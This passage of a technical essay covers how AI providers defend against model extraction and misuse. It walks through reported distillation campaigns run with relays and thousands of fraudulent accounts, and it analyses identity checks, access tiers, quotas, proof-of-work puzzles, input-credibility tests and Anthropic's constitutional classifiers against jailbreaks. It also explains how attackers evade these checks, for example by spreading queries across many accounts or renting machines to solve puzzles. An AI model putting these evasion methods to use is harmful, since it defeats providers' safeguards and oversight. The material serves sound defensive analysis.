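identities, where the brackets mean rounding down. Someone with a hundred times the computing power of the slowest honest machine can pass as a hundred participants.

This limit holds only if all the identities take the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and collect as many identities as they like. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones does not help, because once an attacker has enough false identities, they can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

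Having a central party, the provider, does not by itself exempt a prediction service from this result, because the provider can vouch only for what it has checked. If it has checked an email address, it knows only that the customer can read mail at that address. Unless the provider checks identity documents, the cost of an account limits how many one customer can open.

If a subscription costs $20 a month, a thousand cost $20,000 a month, which would stop a student but not a company that hopes to save millions on training. The provider can't raise the price until the company gives up, because that would also exclude the student, a customer whose budget is the $R_{\min}$ of this market. A monthly fee resembles Douceur's simultaneous test, since the attacker has to pay for all the accounts in the same month. A one-off check at sign-up is weaker, because a patient attacker can pass it a thousand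 times in a row and keep all the accounts.

Free and discounted accounts, which are meant for people with little money, reduce the cost further for impostors as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations as the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and said the company had tightened verification for all of them.

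### Many principals behind one account

Some relays, such as the gateway OpenRouter, forward their customers' queries openly. Others sell access to people the provider refuses to serve. For example, Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and commercial proxy services have emerged to supply it.

When a relay runs many accounts for many customers, each account can carry queries from several customers, and each customer's queries can be spread over many accounts. An account therefore no longer identifies a single principal. Suppose the relay has 1,000 accounts and 500 customers, and one customer sends 100,000 queries in order to copy the model. If the relay spreads them evenly, each account carries 100 of them, mixed with other customers' requests for homework help. A provider that examines one account finds a jumble of unrelated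 queries and little that looks suspicious. If it closes that account, it removes a thousandth of the attack and inconveniences the other customers.

### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using relays and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from Claude over more than 16 million exchanges. It said it had high confidence about which company was responsible in each case.

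| Company | Exchanges | What the queries were after | Evidence Anthropic gave for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
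| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but its traffic had the clearest signs of coordination. Supposedly unrelated accounts sent identical, synchronized patterns of queries and shared payment methods. In some prompts, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that it served as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. In others, DeepSeek had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

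Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, and this variety made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The relays used what Anthropic called "hydra cluster" architectures, large networks of accounts spread across its own API and the cloud platforms that resell Claude. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with those of unrelated customers. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any consultant might write such a prompt, but it became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of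 times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Dividing the totals gives an average of about 670 exchanges per account over the whole period, which is unremarkable for someone who uses a language model at work. Anthropic later alleged a larger campaign in a letter that Freifeld (2026) reported on in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The letter described more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day. The real traffic was probably uneven, but an attacker could run a campaign of this size without any single account standing out by its volume.

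The evidence for attribution also shows how little the accounts themselves revealed. Anthropic relied on network addresses, metadata, infrastructure and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Someone whose metadata can be matched to their public profile has not hidden very carefully, and a more careful team might not have been identified. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records with its announcement, so outsiders cannot check the match themselves.

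Other American companies made similar reports that month. Google Threat Intelligence Group said extraction attacks had increased over the previous year, and The Decoder mentions one campaign of over 100,000 requests against Google's Gemini. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically and had bypassed its access restrictions through third-party routers that disguised where the queries came from.

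### The joint advisory of September 2026

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 8, 2026), the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

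According to the agencies, the companies sent queries to the American developers' own APIs, to cloud providers, and to aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user. They also used a grey market of relays called "transfer stations", which get around geographic restrictions and make queries hard to trace. To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the advisory describes fraudulent sign-ups and single accounts used from many network addresses.

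The advisory recommends three actions to American AI companies:

1. They should detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Signs to look for include heavy use relative to what a subscription costs, new accounts that immediately go to their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business.

2. They should subtly alter their answers to suspected extraction queries, so that the answers are worth less as training data.

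3. They should share intelligence, so that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators can recognise a campaign that each of them sees only in part.

All three assume that sign-up will not keep these customers out. But the signs in the first recommendation are ambiguous. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that a legitimate business with heavy workloads can produce some of them. The Next Web objects to the second recommendation on similar grounds, since an honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

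Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. R1 had already come out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 that DeepSeek released later in the year, but then the dates they give are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so nobody needs a false account to train on its outputs.

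### Replies and criticism

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory, but a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American companies that have distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

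The ministry had argued much the same in July, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, Fable, to build its own model, Kimi K3. According to the introduction to CSET's English translation of that statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that both countries do it widely. The two claims are compatible, but the second does not answer the charge about false accounts. Even if Moonshot had the right to distill models in general, it could still have broken Anthropic's terms by the way it got access to Fable.

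Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, told reporters that K3's gains came from original changes to the architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, while attacking K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied to the White House with a calculation, quoted in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. By Xia's dates, Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to research, distill, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers late in training, which could take much less time.

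Outside researchers have also doubted how much of a model's success distillation explains. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that several pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims about K3. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that the model owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources. Even according to Just Security's article, which calls for sanctions, outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improved the resulting model.

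Other critics look at who benefits from the accusations and when they came. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued in its February announcement that the campaigns strengthened the case for them. By the time of the Alibaba accusation, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Osmonbekov (2026) connected the dispute to whether an AI company can defend its lead. The White House first complained in April, shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted. The September advisory came out the same month as planned talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the April memorandum as part of a new round of technology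 controls.

The American developers have also been accused of hypocrisy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them, alleging that the companies trained on their work illegally.

These are reasons to be careful about the political conclusions and about how much the Chinese models derive from Claude or GPT. They are weaker reasons to doubt the reports of false accounts. Anthropic had little to gain commercially from announcing that tens of thousands of false accounts had passed its sign-up checks, and Google and OpenAI described similar problems. The three agencies' advisory adds less confirmation than it might seem to, since the agencies may have got much of their information from the same companies.

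## Identity checks, access tiers, quotas and prices

A provider can make model extraction harder without reading queries or knowing what an extraction query looks like. It can ask customers for identity documents, reserve its most powerful models for customers it has vetted, cap the number of queries per account, and charge for each query. These measures make accounts harder to get or less useful, so their strength depends largely on how much money and effort an attacker needs to get each account.

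### Identity verification

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a status called Verified Organization, which gave developers access to its more advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), applicants had to show a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API.

The requirements have grown since then. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a business check and an identity check, and some products require both. For the business check, OpenAI asks for the company's legal name and address, and sometimes a tax or registration number, which it may compare with official records. For the identity check, a person photographs a physical ID and may have to take a matching selfie. Each person may verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more risks losing access.

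Anthropic asks for similar documents. Its *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a contractor, Persona, collects and stores the IDs and selfies. Anthropic requires the check only for certain capabilities or when an account looks suspicious. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), signs that a customer is reselling Claude or using it from China, Russia or Iran can trigger the check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for educational, research and startup accounts, though its February announcement did not say how. Verifying only some accounts spares most customers the check, but an attacker can use an account until it looks suspicious.

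The checks exclude some honest people. Both companies reject expired documents, photocopies, student cards and driving licences stored on a phone. OpenAI neither explains a failed check nor overrides it manually, while Anthropic offers to review cases after repeated failures. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, however many companies its owner ran. The developer also worried about what would happen to the biometric data if the verification company went bankrupt or hackers broke into it. People who fail or refuse OpenAI's check keep the access they already have.

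Requiring ID for every account would make false accounts much harder to create. An attacker can create thousands of email addresses in a day, but would need a forged document or a willing person for each verified account, and finding 24,000 willing people would be difficult. If ordinary accounts need no ID, the attacker can use those, so verification protects only the models and features that require it.

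### What verification cannot show about a relay

An identity check identifies whoever opened the account. If the owner of a relay shows a genuine passport, the provider learns the owner's name but nothing about the people who send queries through the account. When OpenAI's scheme began, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that it verified organisations and not their individual users.

According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a relay with 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed the customers Claude's answers. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Anthropic would not have learned who they were even if it had had a valid passport for every account.

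Business checks have a similar gap. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. A registration number shows that such a company exists, but not necessarily who controls it. Relays also use keys stolen from legitimate companies. A key stolen from a verified organisation comes with that organisation's verified status, so stricter verification makes stolen keys more valuable.

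### Access tiers for cybersecurity

Organisations commonly assign permissions in one of two ways. In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "security analyst", and everyone with that role gets them. In attribute-based access control, permissions depend on facts about the person or the request, such as the person's employer or how they logged in. AI companies now combine these methods to decide who may use their models' most dangerous abilities.

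Identity checks are most developed in cybersecurity, where the content of a query is a poor guide to the user's intent. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in a program may want to repair it or to break in, and the words can be the same. Papernot recommended judging content because services often cannot tell who is asking, but in security work the provider often needs that information to decide whether to help.

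In April 2026, Anthropic gave roughly 50 selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too risky for general release because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities. Launch partners in the initiative, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. But it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such a model, far too many to select individually.

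Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI also calls Daybreak, take applications instead.

| Tier | What it is for | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations |
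| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests and exploits, with access to specialised models | Organisations |

The higher tiers require evidence of professional standing. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. These requirements make it hard to qualify through a newly created front company, but they also exclude honest small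 firms in their first year.

In these programmes, authorisation determines how strictly the provider screens content. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the restricted model of that name and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public version has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, and vetted customers get looser safeguards. Every tier prohibits some uses, such as extortion and mass destruction of data.

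Some evidence suggests that restricted access deters extraction. In September, Anthropic reported new campaigns by seven Chinese labs against its public models but said it had seen none against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It may have missed some, and a lab that wants coding or reasoning ability has little reason to attack the restricted version if a public one is nearly as good. On a scientific research benchmark, for example, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Access tiers protect only the abilities that the provider withholds from its public models.

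Tiers also give providers influence over cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the extra checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Granting and revoking access

After a customer passes the review, it must still decide which employees may use the new permissions. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that Anthropic grants access to the organisation, but the access applies only to the workspaces (separate sections of the account) that the organisation selects. Red Team Access allows at most 75 users and Specialized Access at most 25. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

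At OpenAI, too, Daybreak is off until an owner enables it for particular users or projects. On some models, each API request must also specify the higher tier, or the usual safeguards apply. This follows the principle of least privilege, because an approved tester who only wants help with a spreadsheet does not need a model that will write exploits.

The programmes also make stolen credentials less useful. Quick expiry helps because leaked keys can stay visible on websites for months. Anthropic currently accepts API keys for Defense Access only if they expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access, and customers' software will have to use short-lived credentials instead. Individual members of Daybreak need a physical security key, a small device that must be present at login and holds a secret nobody can copy to another machine.

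Both companies can withdraw access after granting it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At OpenAI, individuals who remove the required security key can lose Daybreak approval. Adding the key again does not restore approval automatically, because they must verify their identity again and may face another review. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that users who lose approval return to the standard level of access. OpenAI once removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its own verification process, then apologised and asked them to reapply. In 2026, the US government suspended all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

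Changes to a project's Daybreak access can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, so a project may briefly keep access after it has been withdrawn. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about stale permissions of this kind.

The companies deal with relays mainly through their terms. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access or forward other people's queries, but lets approved partners build the models into security products. Anthropic requires separate approval before a firm uses its access for clients. In a managed service, for instance, the firm's own staff must operate the model, and clients may see only finished work. These rules make one known firm responsible for every query, but the provider still has to detect violations.

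### Quota arithmetic

Most accounts belong to no special tier, and for them the main limit is a quota. Suppose an attacker needs $N$ queries, has $T$ days, and faces a cap of $r$ queries per account per day. Each account can send $rT$ queries, so the attacker needs

$$A = \frac{N}{rT}$$

accounts, rounded up. If each account costs $c$ for the whole campaign, the accounts together cost $cN/(rT)$.

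An attacker who sends 1.2 million queries over 60 days, under a cap of 100 a day per account, needs 200 accounts. At $20 a month each, the accounts cost $8,000 for the two months. A cap of 10 a day raises this to 2,000 accounts and $80,000. Spreading the queries over more time saves the attacker money only if accounts have a one-off cost. With only monthly fees, taking 120 days halves the number of accounts but doubles the months the attacker pays for each, so the total stays the same.

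The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account, but Anthropic did not say how many days they took. If they took 90 days, each account averaged between seven and eight exchanges a day, and only a daily cap below that average would have forced the attackers to get more accounts. Few people would pay for a service limited to seven answers a day. A programmer using an AI agent may send hundreds of requests in a day, because the agent sends a new one after each step of its work.

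Anthropic's September report gives enough detail to work out daily averages for several later campaigns.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, customers' requests passed to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
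| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |

These are averages, and the figure for Zhipu assumes that all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts. A cap of 100 exchanges a day per account would have stopped the programmer before midday but hardly affected Moonshot or Xiaomi. Zhipu would have needed 771 accounts, which is not many. Alibaba would have needed 30,000 at its peak, and at $20 a month each, its monthly bill would have risen from about $70,000 to $600,000, which is perhaps not prohibitive for a company of its size.

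The provider can also charge for each token. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an exchange with 1,000 tokens in and 2,000 out costs about nine cents. The February campaigns' 16 million exchanges would cost $1.4 million if each were that size. A subscription has a fixed fee for any amount of use up to its limits, and $20 monthly subscriptions for all 24,000 accounts in those campaigns would cost $480,000 a month. This helps explain why the companies in the joint advisory bought subscriptions in bulk, and why the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing what subscribers use with what they pay.

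Prices deter only attackers who pay them. Anthropic says relays open accounts with fake or stolen payment cards, in which case $c$ is the price of a stolen card rather than a subscription. Charging per query also does little to protect a small model, since Tramèr and colleagues copied one on Amazon's service for about seven cents.

### Proof of work

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposed requiring computing time from users instead of money. A user's computer must solve a puzzle before the user can read an answer, and the puzzle gets harder if the user's queries reveal more than an honest user's would.

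The puzzle comes from Hashcash, a scheme that Bitcoin mining also uses. The service sends a string of characters, and the user's computer must find an ending that makes the hash of the whole string start with $k$ zeros. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled string of bits. Finding the ending by trial and error takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The service can check the solution with a single attempt.

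To choose $k$, the service estimates how much each query reveals, using a method from differential privacy called PATE. The provider trains many models, called teachers, on separate parts of its training data and lets them vote on the query. If almost all the teachers agree, the answer does not depend much on any particular training record, and the query costs little. If they are divided, a few records could tip the result, and the query costs more. PATE adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to the vote counts, and the cost depends on how likely the noise is to change the winner. Dziedzic and colleagues express this probability as

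$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq i^*} \operatorname{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$, $i^*$ is the leading class, and erfc is a function that falls quickly from 1 towards 0 as the lead grows. In the experiments with handwritten digits there were 250 teachers and $\sigma$ was 10. A vote of 240 to 10 gives a probability of practically zero, and a vote of 130 to 120 gives 0.24.

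The service adds up how much its answers to a user's queries reveal about the training data, and compares the total with the total expected from an honest user who sent the same number of queries. If the difference is $x$, the service sets the solving time in proportion to $a^x$, with $a = 1.0075$ in the experiments, and picks the number of zeros that takes about that long. Dziedzic and colleagues use the information revealed about the training data as a stand-in for how much the answers help someone copy the model.

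The defence was tested on small image classifiers. The table gives the time needed to get all the answers and the accuracy of a copy trained on those answers.

| Task | Who sends the queries | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Honest user | 10,000 | 74 s | 84 s | 98.4% |
| Digits | Attacker with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 s | 21,283 s | 98.7% |
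| Objects | Honest user | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| Objects | Attacker with photographs of other things | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 87.8% |
| Objects | Attacker with photographs of the right kind | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |

Honest users waited 14% longer for digits and 23% longer for objects, while the attackers with unsuitable pictures waited 289 and 174 times as long. But the defence slowed the attacker with suitable pictures by only 24%, because it penalises unusual queries and this attacker's queries were ordinary. This attacker also got the best copy of the object classifier.

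Dziedzic and colleagues note that an attacker may find it hard to collect suitable inputs. A relay, however, gets them from its customers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed Claude real conversations between users and the companies' own models. A provider would need a different way to score queries to a language model, but any score based on how unusual a query is would probably be low for these conversations.

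Rented computers weaken the defence further. The longest wait in the table, 86,185 seconds, is just under 24 hours on one machine. An attacker who divides the work among 100 similar machines can finish in about 15 minutes and pays for the same 24 machine-hours, which might cost a few dollars. Douceur's limit restricts how much harder the puzzles can be made, since the slowest honest customer must still be able to solve them.

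Splitting the queries among several accounts helps the attacker even more, because puzzle difficulty grows exponentially with each account's excess cost. If one account has accumulated an excess of 1,000, its next puzzle takes $1.0075^{1000}$, or about 1,760, times as long as a puzzle for a user with no excess. If ten accounts have an excess of 100 each, their next puzzles take only 2.1 times as long each, or 21 times for all ten together. As future work, Dziedzic and colleagues suggest basing each puzzle's difficulty on the query alone, so that splitting gives no advantage. Ordinary-looking queries would still get very easy puzzles, however many of them one attacker sent.

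## Screening one request and its answer

Admission control depends on what a query contains, unlike identity checks, quotas and prices. Papernot proposed a form of it for services that cannot identify their users. The provider runs the model in a sandbox, so the output cannot yet reach the user. A separate check then examines the input and output together, and the service releases or withholds the answer.

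Screening a request after the model has produced its output uses computing time on answers that may be withheld, but it lets the check compare the request with the output. For example, a fraud classifier might receive a $4,000 order from a new customer abroad and return a risk score of 5. Neither the order nor the score is unusual by itself, but the combination is suspicious if similar orders normally score above 60, because someone may have adjusted the order's details until the score fell.

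Nobody can state exactly which inputs a model is meant for, so practical checks measure something else instead.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest check releases an answer only if the model's confidence is high enough. Most neural-network classifiers compute a score $z_j$ for each class $j$ and convert the scores into confidences with a formula called softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

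A classifier's confidences add up to 1 even when none of the classes fits the input. Papernot's example is a medical insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. Given the records of a short-sighted patient, the model still divides its confidence among those three classes. High confidence in one class means only that the other two fit worse, and the training data may not have included anyone like this patient.

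An attacker can also raise the confidence by altering the input, which changes the size of the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the leading class a confidence of 67%. If an alteration triples them to 6, 3 and 0, the confidence rises to 95%. A threshold of 90% would stop the first answer and release the second. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that neural networks are often more confident about the wrong label of an adversarial example than about the right label of the original input.

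### Support from the training data

Papernot and McDaniel proposed checking whether the training examples support a prediction. A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers. Their method, deep k-nearest neighbours, finds the training examples whose lists are most similar to the input's at each layer and compares those examples' labels with the prediction.

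1. In advance, the provider runs all the training examples through the network and stores every layer's output along with each example's correct label.

2. When a query arrives, the service runs it through the network. At each layer, it finds the $k$ training examples whose outputs are most similar. Papernot and McDaniel used $k = 75$.

3. For each possible label, the service counts how many of these neighbours, over all the layers, have a different label. The count is the nonconformity score.

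4. The service compares this score with the scores of a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the provider kept out of training. It works out what share of them scored at least as high.

5. The label with the largest share becomes the prediction, and the share itself is the prediction's "credibility".

If $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of the neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$, and the network has $l$ layers, the nonconformity score of input $x$ with label $j$ is

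$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}\right|$$

If $A$ is the set of calibration scores, the share in the fourth step is

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

Suppose a three-layer network reads handwritten digits, so each image has 225 neighbours. For a clearly written 7, perhaps 20 of them have another label. If 600 of 750 calibration images scored 20 or more, the credibility is 0.8. Now suppose an attacker alters a picture of a 1 so that the network reads it as a 7. A small alteration usually grows from layer to layer, so at the early layers the picture still resembles other 1s, and 140 of its neighbours have a label other than 7. If only 15 calibration images scored that high, and no other digit has more support, the credibility is 0.02.

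The method hardly changed accuracy on ordinary inputs (99.1% instead of 99.2% for handwritten digits). Papernot and McDaniel then gave two networks inputs unlike any in their training data. A good measure should be low for such inputs.

| Network trained on | Input | Average softmax confidence | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45 degrees | 31% | 9% |
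| House numbers | Photographs of animals and objects | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45 degrees | 33% | 18% |

The results for adversarial examples were mixed. Papernot and McDaniel tested the method against three standard attacks on a network that reads traffic signs. Against one attack, it recovered the correct label for 74.5% of the altered images, compared with 3% for the network alone. Against another, it recovered 13.6%, compared with 6.5%. Most of the wrong predictions had low credibility, so a service could have withheld them. They also tried an attack designed to defeat the method, which changed the prediction for 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70% of house numbers. Many of the resulting images had changed so much that a person would also have struggled to read them.

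An input has a credibility of 0.1 when only a tenth of the calibration examples have as little support as it does, so a service that refuses everything below 0.1 may refuse up to about a tenth of its legitimate inputs. To refuse no more than one in a thousand, the service would need a threshold of around 0.001. A calibration set of 750 examples is too small to measure a credibility that low, and the average printed letter, with a credibility of 0.06, would pass easily.

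### Why detecting adversarial examples is hard

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time is unlimited, detecting that someone has tampered with an input is almost as hard as classifying the input correctly despite the tampering, even though detection seems easier.

The proof needs a measure of distance between inputs, such as how much the pixels of two images differ. A detector is a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either refuses or gives the correct label. From such a detector, Tramèr built a classifier that never refuses and correctly labels every version within $\epsilon/2$. It handles an altered input $\hat{x}$ as follows.

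1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it returns a label, use that label.

2. If it refuses, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ until you find one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

The search always finds something, because the original $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may come across a different input $x'$ first, but its label is correct too, because $x'$ cannot be far from $x$:

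$$d(x,x') \leq d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Within that distance, the detector never accepts an input that it labels wrongly. A similar result holds for codes that protect messages from noise, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

This classifier is impractical because its search would take far too long. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classification is limited more by data than by computing power. So if a detector's reported results imply a classifier much better than any researchers have built, the results are probably wrong.

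Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed. One detector for small colour photographs was reported to be at least 75% accurate against alterations up to a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier at the time reached 30% at that distance. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that took no account of the detector. Many early detectors later failed against attackers who knew of them and adapted.

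For defences with a mathematical guarantee, the published results agree closely with the theorem. The best guaranteed classifier that Tramèr considered classified 39% of images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. The best guaranteed detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255, twice as large.

Detection can still be useful to a prediction service despite the theorem. The theorem concerns whether an input that fools the detector exists, and an outsider still has to find that input by sending queries. It also covers only alterations whose size can be measured by a mathematical distance. Tramèr could not extend it to adversarial patches, which alter one area of an image as a sticker would, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not such a distance.

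### Classifiers that read prompts and answers

These methods do not carry over easily to language models. A paragraph of text has no single correct label that neighbouring examples could support. Distance is also a problem, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. Language-model providers therefore tend to define the content they want to block and train other models to recognise it.

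In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used this approach against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work for nearly every question in a field, because an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable answers to many questions.

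The classifiers' training data starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is not, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions on each item, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds harmless material from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like. To block something new, the company can change the list, generate new data and retrain the classifiers.

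One classifier reads the prompt. A second reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer. This is a compromise between a sandbox and a service that streams its text, because each piece of the answer needs approval but the user does not have to wait for the whole answer.

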